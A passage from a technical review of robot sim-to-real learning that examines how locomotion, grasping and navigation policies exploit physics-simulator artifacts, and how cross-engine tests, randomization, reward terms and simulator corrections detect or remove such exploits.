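where Tᵢ is the measured match for tested gait i, and the weight wᵢ gets smaller the more gait i differs from gait x in those features.

Evolution then maximizes simulated distance and estimated transferability as two separate goals. Every 20 generations, the program picks the gait that differs most from the rest, runs it on the robot and updates the estimate. After 200 generations, the developer chooses the fastest gait whose transferability is above a set minimum.

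The resulting gaits covered about the same distance on the robot as in simulation. They also went farther on the robot than gaits from any of the other methods, including direct optimization on the robot with 20 trials. They fell short of the best possible distance, which was about 1,500 millimeters both in simulation and on the robot. The method gives up some simulated performance, including some that may have transferred to the robot, to favor gaits that the simulator models reliably.

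This approach could filter out some contact exploits directly. Mouret and colleagues mention that in many simulations, robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A few trials on the real robot would be enough to show that gaits with a high center of mass don't transfer. These trials also expose errors that every physics engine shares, although a low score doesn't identify the cause.

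Researchers could also use the 5,500 real runs to evaluate a cross-engine test, by running the same grid of gaits in a second engine. This would give the test's catch rate (the share of failing gaits it flags) and false alarm rate (the share of working gaits it flags) for this robot, and show which regions of bad gaits pass. Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 policies that fail on the robot, and estimating the false alarm rate takes a similar number that work. Hardware trials on this scale are feasible, since 5,500 ten-second runs add up to only about 15 hours of walking.

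### From PhysX to MuJoCo

A common form of the test today is to train a policy in Isaac Gym or Isaac Lab and rerun it in MuJoCo. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the engines behind the main training systems. Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab use PhysX, Genesis has its own engine, and MuJoCo Playground and mjlab run versions of MuJoCo adapted to graphics processors. For a policy trained in either of those last two, a rerun in ordinary MuJoCo mostly checks the software and its rounding, because the rules for contact stay the same.

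*∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) offers a way to measure how much two engines differ before testing any policy in them. Lu and Chen placed a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in thousands of states, advanced each by one 20-millisecond control step, and compared the resulting velocities with those from a high-precision run of MuJoCo. MuJoCo Warp, a version for graphics processors, typically differed by about one part in a million. Genesis differed by 5.5%, and by about 10% when parts of the robot touched each other. Testing a MuJoCo-trained policy in MuJoCo Warp therefore exposes it to almost no new physics. The comparison doesn't show how much of Genesis's difference comes from its contact rules and how much from settings, or which engine is closer to a real G1.

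Even switching from PhysX to MuJoCo may change less than expected. MuJoCo can model friction with either a round cone or a pyramid, and Lu and Chen's model of the G1 uses the pyramid. With the pyramid, grip depends on direction, as it does in PhysX. A developer who wants to catch gaits that exploit this dependence would have to select the round cone.

*SKooP* shows how hard it can be to decide whether a policy has passed a test in a second simulator. It trained a four-legged robot, Xiaomi's CyberDog 2, in Isaac Gym to stand up and step on its hind legs, then tested it in MuJoCo. The tests varied friction and motor inertia, added weight and pushed the robot. The robot didn't fail in any of the reported runs, so by that standard the policy passed.

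Its control of turning was much worse, however. These are the mean squared errors in following the commanded speeds:

| Test | Forward and sideways, Isaac Gym | Forward and sideways, MuJoCo | Turning, Isaac Gym | Turning, MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Friction 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Extra 0.5 kg | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Pushes | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

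The error in forward and sideways speed was slightly lower in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym, but the turning error was roughly two to three times as high. Random variation doesn't seem large enough to explain the higher turning error. Two tests in Isaac Gym with the same listed settings gave turning errors of 0.17 and 0.23, a smaller difference than the one between the simulators.

A robot turning on two feet has to twist or slide them on the floor, so the turning error could come from differences in contact physics between the simulators. If so, the policy may have learned a way of turning that works only in Isaac Gym. The researchers consider MuJoCo more accurate than Isaac Gym, but they didn't run the policy on a real CyberDog, so these results don't show whether the error would also occur on the robot.

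### Sound policies that fail because of a setting

*SKooP* reports a failure in MuJoCo at zero rotor inertia that shows clearly how a setting can cause a false alarm. A motor turning a joint must also spin its own rotor, which resists changes in speed. The researchers trained their policies at Isaac Gym's default of zero, yet the policies worked in MuJoCo with the inertia set to 0.002 or 0.005 kilogram square meters. The failure therefore seems to come from using zero in MuJoCo rather than from training at zero.

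The paper doesn't explain the failure, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a joint controller applies a braking torque of k times the joint speed v, and the simulator updates the speed once per time step h. If I is the total inertia at the joint, the new speed is

v′ = (1 − hk/I)v

With h = 0.005 seconds, k = 0.5 and a light foot with I = 0.001, the factor in brackets is −1.5, so the joint reverses direction and speeds up by 50% at every step. Adding a rotor inertia of 0.005 changes the factor to 0.58, so the joint slows down smoothly. An engine that handles damping differently, or takes shorter steps, might not have the problem.

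A developer who copied every setting from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo would see the robot thrash and might discard a good policy. The failure would also look like an exploit, since the behavior works in one engine and fails in the other. Real rotors have inertia, so the copied value was wrong in both simulators, but it made the robot thrash only in MuJoCo.

Such problems may cause many of the failures in cross-engine tests, perhaps including those of the PolySim policies transferred between two PhysX simulators. One safeguard is to first check the second simulator with a policy already known to work, as the researchers did with the ANYmal D model.

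*UniLab* trains policies in either a version of MuJoCo or another engine, MotrixSim. Both engines share one definition of the task, including the robot's state, its actions and the randomization. This avoids some of the mistakes people can make when rebuilding a task by hand, though each engine still has its own robot model and solver. Jia and colleagues mainly measure training speed, so their main results don't show how well a pass in one engine predicts success on a robot.

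Running policies in both directions can also help to find the cause. If one simulator is simply harder, policies from both should score lower there. If policies have adapted to their own simulator, each should do best at home. Lu and Chen ran such a comparison between MuJoCo Warp and NablaEngine, an engine they wrote to compute MuJoCo's physics faster for the G1. Their policies copy 40 recorded human motions, and the score is the share of the maximum reward earned, with nothing more for a clip after a fall. These are averages over three training runs, or five for the last row:

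| Trained in | Amount of training | Score in MuJoCo Warp | Score in NablaEngine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NablaEngine | 6,000 updates | 0.809 | 0.819 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 6,000 updates | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| NablaEngine | 29,000 updates | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| NablaEngine, final method | 24,000 updates | 0.930 | 0.930 |

Early in training, policies did about 0.01 better in NablaEngine, where they were trained, than in MuJoCo Warp. That difference may be noise, because scoring the same policy twice in MuJoCo Warp can change the result by 0.01 to 0.04 if the robot falls in one of the clips. The difference disappeared after longer training, but it should have grown if the policies had been learning to exploit quirks of NablaEngine's code.

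### Bad policies that pass because the engines agree

The nearly perfect transfer in those results provides little evidence about contact exploits, because both engines use the same contact model. If a gait gained reward in MuJoCo from the slow creep of a loaded foot, the foot would also creep in NablaEngine and the gait would keep its score.

Two policies from earlier versions of the method worked on a real G1. Each ran seven trials of walking, dancing and fighting motions without a fall, while a team member held a slack safety strap. This is an encouraging sign that MuJoCo's physics is realistic, but both policies had passed the MuJoCo test, so the trials don't show how often the test would catch a policy that fails on the robot.

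Whether self-collisions were turned on mattered far more than which of the two engines was used. *InstantTrack*, a publicly released program for the same task, originally trained policies in MuJoCo Warp with self-collisions turned off, so the robot's limbs could pass through each other. Its policies scored 0.87 in that simulator but only 0.75 in NablaEngine. Lu and Chen found that turning on self-collisions in MuJoCo Warp, with nothing else changed, also gave 0.75. The different collision shapes accounted for only about 0.02, and the number of solver rounds had no measurable effect.

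This comes close to a correction test. Real limbs can't pass through each other, and making the simulated ones solid lowered the policy's score by about 14%, so at least part of its reward depended on impossible motion. Lu and Chen don't describe the motions, so we don't know whether the policy gained from moves such as passing an arm through the torso or had never learned to keep its limbs apart. The second explanation seems more likely for much of the loss. When *InstantTrack* trained with self-collisions on, its score leveled off at 0.890, compared with 0.900 when they were off. The two figures come from different scoring programs, but they suggest that passing through itself gave the robot almost no advantage over moving properly.

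A cross-engine test would catch these policies only if the second simulator had self-collisions turned on. If the developer copied the training settings, the policies could keep their high scores in any engine. Leaving self-collisions off and using fewer collision shapes makes training faster. In Lu and Chen's timings of Isaac Lab with PhysX, a control step for 4,096 simulated G1 robots took 27.5 milliseconds with the default three collision boxes, and 54.1 milliseconds with 38 shapes and self-collisions. A developer can reasonably train with the simpler model and still test with the full one, because the test needs far fewer simulated robots.

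The same problem arises with any error in a shared robot model. If the robot's description file misplaces the pelvis's center of mass, loading that file into a second engine repeats the mistake. The Cassie policies whose falls on the real robot were probably caused by this error might well have passed a test in a second engine that used the same file. In Eaton's test, the two simulators came with similar but separately built models of the Nao, so testing in Webots could expose V-REP's error in the center of mass.

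A developer could run the test twice to catch such shared mistakes, first with matched settings to look for effects of the engine, and then with the second engine's most realistic settings. A policy that passes the first run and fails the second probably depends on a setting, and changing the settings back one at a time should show which one.

### A mug lifted in two engines

There is less evidence for grasps than for walking. Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to pick up mugs by the handle. The policy learned in Isaac Sim with PhysX. The researchers then ran it without further training in Newton, a newer physics simulator, and on a real arm with five mugs it had never seen:

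| Where the policy ran | Upright mugs | Upside-down mugs |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX | 93% | 94% |
| Newton | 85–90% across both positions | 85–90% across both positions |
| Real arm | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The grasp success rate fell by 3 to 9 percentage points in Newton. This is a small drop for a policy trained without varying friction or mass, and it suggests the grasps don't depend heavily on something peculiar to PhysX. But a trial counted as a success if the robot held the handle and lifted the mug 10 centimeters. A weak grip might meet that standard, so the test is poor at detecting a policy that relies on false holding forces.

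The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 real trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. The scores from Newton and PhysX both fall within that interval, so these trials don't establish which engine predicts the real success rate better, although Newton's score was closer to the observed 80%.

The types of failure are more informative than the success rates, which hide a difference between PhysX and the real arm. In PhysX, the mug tipped or fell in about 0.5% of upright trials and 0.2% of upside-down ones, and nearly all the other failures were empty grasps. On the real arm, it tipped or fell in one of ten trials in each position. If the PhysX rates held on the real arm, two or more such accidents in 20 trials would happen in only about one in 400 experiments. Qiu and colleagues attribute the real arm's failures to poor alignment with the handle, caused by perception errors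 and variation in contact, either of which could tip a mug.

The experiment also can't measure how often Newton catches real failures that PhysX misses, because the policy worked well everywhere. Measuring this would require grasps that succeed in PhysX but fail on the real arm.

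## What share of exploit-like behaviors was removed, and which kinds survived?

No published study appears to have measured what share of simulator exploits either method removes. That would take two counts. Researchers would have to confirm a set of exploits by correcting the artifact behind each one, then count how many are gone after filtering:

share removed = confirmed exploits absent after filtering / confirmed exploits before filtering

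For a cross-engine test, an exploit is absent if the test rejects the policy that contains it. For dynamics randomization and simulator ensembles, the comparison is between two equally large batches of policies, one trained with the method and one without:

share removed = 1 − (exploits in the filtered batch / exploits in the unfiltered batch)

This figure can be negative, because a method could create more exploits than it removes.

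Success on hardware doesn't measure the share of exploits removed, because policies also fail on robots for other reasons. Randomization raised the median score of OpenAI's hand from 0 to 13 targets, for example, but some or all of that gain could have come from fixing problems other than exploits. Suppose 60 of 100 policies fail on a robot, 50 because of motor lag and 10 because of contact exploits. Fixing only the lag would cut failures by 83%, from 60 to 10, without removing any exploits, while removing only the exploits would cut failures by 17%, to 50.

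Counting failures on the robot can miss the removal of an exploit, because a policy with several faults may lose its exploit and still fall because of a motor problem. It can also miss an exploit that remains, because the policy may still work on the robot, only a little more slowly than in simulation. The Laikago policies that Xie and colleagues trained without randomization walked on the robot, so counting failures would have found nothing to remove, whether or not the policies contained exploits.

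### Agents that slid along walls

The nearest measured case involves navigation by a wheeled robot rather than a gait or a grasp. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested how well Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator, predicts performance on a real robot. They trained nine agents to drive to a given point using a camera, then scanned a laboratory room to make a copy of it in Habitat. They ran each agent 45 times in the room and 45 times in the copy. The real runs took about 40 hours.

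With the settings of a public 2019 competition, nearly all the agents reached the goal almost every time in the Habitat simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, so simulated success was almost useless for choosing an agent.

The researchers looked for the reason and found agents taking shortcuts along walls. An agent that drives into an obstacle in Habitat slides along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors make it stop. Habitat's scoring increased the advantage of sliding because it measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through a wall. An agent's recorded path could therefore be shorter than any path a robot could drive.

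Kadian and colleagues changed Habitat so that sliding could be turned off. Without retraining the agents, they tried both settings with eleven levels of random error in the agents' movements. The simulator matched the robot best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of agent pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. (These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents.)

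Sliding was removed by correcting the simulator, not by randomization. Adding random movement error in training probably wouldn't have discouraged sliding, since sliding works at every level of error and makes a badly aimed move less harmful. But no agent trained with both sliding and random error, so the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers also ran the agents in scanned homes with sliding on and off, which amounts to a correction test. The table gives the score for short, successful paths, averaged over the three agents in each row:

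| Training | Homes, sliding on | Homes, sliding off | Real robot in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no random error | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Sliding off, half the measured error | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Sliding off, full measured error | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their score when it was turned off. The other two groups lost 20% and 34%, although they had never trained with sliding and so couldn't have learned to exploit it. Sliding helps any agent that bumps into a wall, so only the extra loss among agents trained with it is evidence of a learned exploit. That extra loss looks real, because each of the three agents trained with sliding lost a larger fraction of its score than any of the other six.

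The last column is more surprising because these agents averaged as much on the robot as the better of the other two groups, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The laboratory may have had fewer walls that were useful to slide along than the homes did. In its simulated copy, turning sliding off lowered these agents' scores by only about a quarter. Another possible reason is that the other two groups trained with a model of movement error that the researchers suspect was unrealistic. Anyone judging these agents by their average on the robot would have missed the exploit.

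### The same artifact six years later

Sliding remained Habitat's default setting. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that most published code for the task switched it off, but that a recent method with impressive results had left it on. In this task, the agent sees a photograph taken at the goal and has to drive there. They trained a small network like that method's, and a larger one whose vision component had already learned to compare camera positions. These are the success rates, all in simulation:

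| Network | Trained and tested with sliding | Same agent, sliding off | After further training without sliding | Trained without sliding from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.6% | 54.6% | 65.7% | 31.7% |
| Larger, with pre-trained vision | 90.5% | 59.5% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Each agent lost about 30 percentage points when sliding was turned off. In most of the small network's remaining failures, the agent got stuck far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide past obstacles. Some of the loss would affect any agent that touches a wall, as in the earlier experiment. There is no figure here for clean-trained agents tested with sliding on.

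When tested without sliding, the small network trained with it scored 54.6%, compared with 31.7% for the one trained without it. Monaci and colleagues think that without sliding, the untrained agent kept getting stuck and rarely saw the goal, so its vision improved little. The artifact made training easier, and some of what the agent learned did not depend on it. Discarding every policy that lost reward in the correction test would therefore have removed the better agent.

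Training exploit-like behaviors further in the corrected simulator worked better than discarding them. Correcting an artifact removes every exploit of it by definition, but someone has to know about the artifact first. Randomization and cross-engine tests are attractive mainly because they might catch artifacts that nobody has noticed.

### Which kinds survive

Nobody has run either filter on a set of confirmed exploits, so the two middle columns below are predictions based on how the filters work. The last column gives the evidence that such behaviors exist.

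| Kind of behavior | After dynamics randomization | After a test in a second engine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of an artifact present at every setting of one engine | Survives | Usually fails | Artifact measured, learned exploit predicted |
| Exploit of an artifact that the simulators share | Survives | Survives | Documented in Habitat |
| Exploit used only when the policy detects favorable physics | Survives | Can survive | Predicted |
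| Behavior that earns the reward under any physics | Survives | Survives | Documented, but not a simulator exploit |

For artifacts that persist across an engine's settings, Zhou and colleagues provide a useful measurement. They placed the can from their basket task at 300 resting positions in the simulated basket, without a robot, and counted how often the engine threw it out:

| Engine and change | Positions where the can flew out | Typical exit speed |
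|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver rounds | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Making the can ten times heavier left the artifact almost unchanged, although mass is one of the quantities developers randomize most often and OpenAI's randomization changed its block far less. Adding solver rounds nearly doubled the exit speed, though one might expect it to improve accuracy. Switching to MuJoCo mostly removed the artifact, but stiffer contacts brought much of it back. In Bullet, an overlap of 2 centimeters pushed the can out at about 1 meter per second with default settings and at 10 meters per second with stronger error correction. A second engine might therefore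 expose a policy that relied on this push, if the engine's settings kept the push weak enough.

These tests measured the artifact alone, with no policy exploiting it. When Zhou and colleagues replayed 21 failed episodes with the heavier can, 14 succeeded, even though the can's speed still typically reached 3.7 meters per second. Changing a parameter can turn a failure into a success without removing the artifact, which is another reason not to count exploits by success rates.

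Sliding along walls is the best-documented exploit of an artifact that several simulators share. According to Kadian and colleagues, the navigation simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab enabled sliding by default, as Habitat did, and it was common in simulators built on game physics. Developers chose it because it makes a character easier for a person to steer. An agent that had learned to slide in Habitat could have passed a test in one of those simulators and then stopped when it hit a real wall. Settings copied from one simulator to another, such as the humanoid's disabled self-collisions, can hide an exploit in the same way.

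No one has documented a policy that uses an exploit only when it detects favorable physics, although the policies for OpenAI's hand and Cassie stored the kind of information such a policy would need. An ordinary correction test could easily miss this behavior. In the earlier friction example, the average return of the policy with memory falls from 8.67 to 8 when the artifact is removed, an 8% loss that might be mistaken for noise. Within the favorable range of friction, its return falls from 12 to 8. Researchers would have to compare returns separately at each friction value to find this kind of exploit.

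Like flipping the red block, foot dragging and rapid stepping can earn the reward under any physics. A reward based only on forward speed and staying upright does not favor lifting the feet. *Learning to Walk in Costume*, a 2025 paper on humanoids in bulky character costumes, describes a policy that took rapid steps without raising its legs properly when trained without a reference walking motion. Boeing's foot-scraping gait, which also worked on the real robot, may be another example.

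Someone who identifies exploits by eye would probably also wrongly count odd behaviors that don't exploit the simulator. If 20 of 40 odd gaits were real exploits and randomization removed only those 20, that person would report that it had removed half of the exploits, when it had removed all of them.

### Reward terms against dragging and jerky steps

Developers usually get rid of these gaits by changing the reward. *AgentWorld* (2025), a simulation platform for mobile robots, lists a reward for the time each foot spends in the air, so that the robot lifts its feet instead of dragging them, and a penalty for feet that slide. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) gives typical formulas:

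air-time reward = 2.0 × Σ (t − 0.2)

slip penalty = −0.15 × (sideways and forward foot speed)²

Here t is the time a foot spends in the air, in seconds. A step that lasts 0.1 seconds loses 0.2 points, while one that lasts 0.3 seconds earns 0.2. Rapid shuffling therefore reduces the reward even if the robot moves at the right speed.

The slip penalty would do little against the slow creep of a loaded foot in MuJoCo. The penalty is about 0.04 points for a foot dragging at half a meter per second and 0.000015 points for one creeping at 1 centimeter per second, compared with a maximum reward of 1 point for matching the commanded speed. Extra grip on the diagonal wouldn't trigger the penalty, because a foot that grips too well doesn't slip. These terms suppress gaits that look wrong, so they may miss a contact exploit that looks fine.

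Most successful recipes combine randomization with reward terms that discourage unwanted movement. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal in Isaac Gym with random pushes and ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25. They also rewarded longer steps, because the result was "more visually appealing", and penalized high torques, rapid joint acceleration and sudden changes in the joint targets. They didn't train a policy without these terms, so it's unclear whether randomization alone would have left the robot shuffling.

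Humanoid developers often use more than 20 reward terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a much shorter list that still produces policies that transfer to real robots. The list omits most posture terms but keeps a term for foot height, a penalty for crossing the feet and a penalty for changing the policy's commands from one step to the next (the action rate).

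Several teams have removed individual reward terms to test their effects. *SKATER* (2026) trained a humanoid on roller skates to move by pushing its feet apart and drawing them together. Without the penalty for wheels slipping sideways, the measured slip rose from 0.191 to 2.541 and the robot used the most energy of any version. Without the reward for symmetry, it shuffled with its feet barely off the ground. The researchers say the symmetry term mainly improves the gait, since a shuffling robot can stay upright.

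In *Acrobotics* (2025), Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis trained a simulated ANYmal to cross an obstacle course. Their standard policies completed it in roughly 87% to 100% of attempts. Training without the air-time reward lowered completion to 60%, and training without the action-rate penalty lowered it to 0.2%. That last policy failed to learn the task; it hadn't found an exploit that the penalty normally suppresses. The researchers caution that the contribution of individual reward terms is hard to judge, because some exist only to make the gait look natural, which has no simple measure.

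Jerky motion can remain even when training includes domain randomization. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 in Isaac Lab with domain randomization. The lower body's action rate in simulation was 11.99 with only a simple action-rate penalty and 5.92 with rewards designed for smoothness. Some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited their simulator by twitching rapidly, so smoothness rewards might remove a few real exploits. The drop in action rate shows that the motion became smoother, but it doesn't show that the rewards removed any reliance on false simulated forces.

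A penalty on jerky motion can also fail when a gait gains more reward from the added speed than it loses to the penalty. Panchal and colleagues therefore replaced the smoothness rewards with limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and action rate. As a joint nears a limit, the training program becomes more likely to count the episode as over, and the policy then loses all future reward from that episode. On the real robot, this reduced the upper body's action rate by a factor of 2.5 compared with smoothness rewards.

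Randomization can work against such reward terms. In tests of the quiet home robot, more randomization usually made the gait more robust but could also make it noisier. In the costume experiments, reward terms alone weren't enough, and the robot learned proper foot movements only when it had a reference motion to copy.

### Rewarding only believable contact

Developers can also target contact directly. *Physical AI* points out that a soft contact model can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam, so insertion tasks are an obvious place to try this.

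Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot arm in Isaac Gym to insert pegs into holes with about half a millimeter of clearance. They were concerned that the policy would exploit overlaps between the simulated parts, so they measured the deepest overlap in every episode. If it exceeded 1 millimeter, the training program ignored that episode's return. Otherwise it multiplied the return by

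1 − tanh(d/ε)

where d is the deepest overlap and ε sets how quickly the weight shrinks. They compared this method with ordinary training, with discarding alone and with weighting alone.

Their scoring is closer to a count of exploits than almost any other in the literature. They tested each policy in 5,000 simulated trials and reported success at several limits on overlap, from half a millimeter to no limit. The combined method succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit. None of the other three methods exceeded 40% at the strictest or loosest limit.

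The policy from ordinary training scored badly both when every success counted and under the strict limit. If it had learned to force pegs through the walls of the holes, it should have scored badly only under the strict limit. Overlaps may still have earned it some reward for bringing the peg closer to its target, without producing a finished insertion. The method clearly improved learning, but the success rates don't measure how many exploits it removed. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out dynamics randomization, so they offer no comparison with it.

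*ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) guides training with contacts from a single human demonstration on the real robot. The method represents each object as a cluster of small spheres and adjusts the spheres until the simulated object moves much as the real one did. It then replays the demonstration in the simulator and records which parts touch at each stage. The policy earns reward for bringing those same parts together in the same order. It earns no extra reward for inserting the block by an unexpected route, such as wedging it through a corner.

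The test was to put a 40-millimeter block into a 42-millimeter square hole. All versions used the same policy to pick up and align the block, and differed only in how they learned to insert it. These are successes on the real robot:

| Object shapes in the simulator | Reward for demonstrated contacts | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the demonstration | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Original | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

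The difference between 16 and 6 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 10 could be. With the original shapes, the contact reward didn't help at all, and the block hit the rim of the hole and jammed. A policy that reproduces the right sequence of contacts still fails if the simulator puts the edges of the hole in the wrong place.

Kim and colleagues write that the contact reward keeps a policy from exploiting unrealistic contacts. But they measured transfer on a single task and didn't check whether the failed policies had used false forces. The reward specifies which parts touch, not how hard they push or whether they creep, so a false force at one of the demonstrated contacts could survive. To save computing time, the simulator leaves out collisions for spheres that never touched anything in the demonstration and instead penalizes the policy for overlapping them. If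 that penalty is too weak, it could create a new exploit.

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of a real G1 robot to correct the simulator. The researchers replay the recorded commands in simulation and train a second network to adjust them until the simulated motion matches the real one. Then they freeze that network and train the policy further in the corrected simulator. For instance, if the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands, and a jump that was possible only in the original simulator no longer works in the corrected one.

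Their method tracked agile motions more accurately than dynamics randomization, which they say can make policies too cautious. It can correct only what joint commands can influence, so it might reduce the effect of a false push from the floor without removing it. It also kept penalties for slipping and for sudden changes in commands. As with the other remedies, we can't tell from the better tracking how many exploits disappeared.

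### A study that would measure the share

The missing study would begin with a list of artifacts and a narrow correction for each. Two versions of PhysX already provide a suitable comparison. Zhou and colleagues traced their flying cans to version 5.3.1, which treats some very small triangles in an object's surface as having no area and can then calculate a 2-centimeter overlap between bodies that are 15 millimeters apart. Using the smaller threshold from version 5.4.0 reduced the number of scripted demonstrations with an artifact from 18 to 1 on one task and from 6 to 0 on another. Habitat's sliding switch and the self-collision setting for humanoids are equally easy to turn on and off.

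Researchers would train a large batch of policies with the artifact present and no filter, using a different random seed for each. They would run every policy with and without the artifact over many episodes. Even agents that never learned the exploit normally lose some performance when the artifact is removed, as the Habitat results show. To measure this normal loss, researchers would train a control batch in the corrected simulator. They would count a policy as exploiting the artifact only if it lost more performance than nearly all the control policies did.

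That cutoff has to be strict. If 200 of 1,000 policies are exploits, a cutoff that 5% of sound policies exceed would add about 40 false exploits to the count, while one that 1% exceed would add eight.

For a cross-engine test, about 96 confirmed exploits would be enough to estimate the share caught to within 10 percentage points. The number comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, in the least favorable case of a true share of one half:

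n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If a fifth of the policies contain an exploit, a study would need to examine about 480 policies to find 96 that do. The same study could measure false alarms by also running the policies without exploits in the second engine.

Dynamics randomization and ensembles require testing more policies, because the number of exploits varies by chance in both batches. If a fifth of the unfiltered policies contain an exploit and the method removes half of these exploits, estimating the share removed to within 10 percentage points takes about 1,250 policies per batch, with about 250 confirmed exploits in the unfiltered batch. Choosing an artifact that policies exploit more often during training would greatly reduce the number needed. If 80% of unfiltered policies exploited it, about 170 policies per batch would be enough.

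This is practical for walking. Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, training two batches of 1,250 policies would take about a week, and two batches of 170 would take less than a day. Hand manipulation or the use of several physics engines would require much more computing time.

The comparison should also include a batch with extra reward terms but no randomization, since slip and smoothness penalties might account for part of the effect people attribute to randomization. The correction test should cover the filtered policies, with separate tests at each friction value for policies with memory. A sample of policies should run on the robot to check that the correction made the simulator more realistic, not just different.

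The researchers should report the share of exploits removed separately for each artifact. If 90 of 96 exploits rely on the same kick from the floor, the overall share is a good estimate for that kick but provides almost no evidence about the other artifacts. Artifacts that researchers switch on deliberately may be easier to filter out than those nobody has found yet. Rerunning seemingly sound policies with a much shorter time step could reveal some of the undiscovered artifacts.
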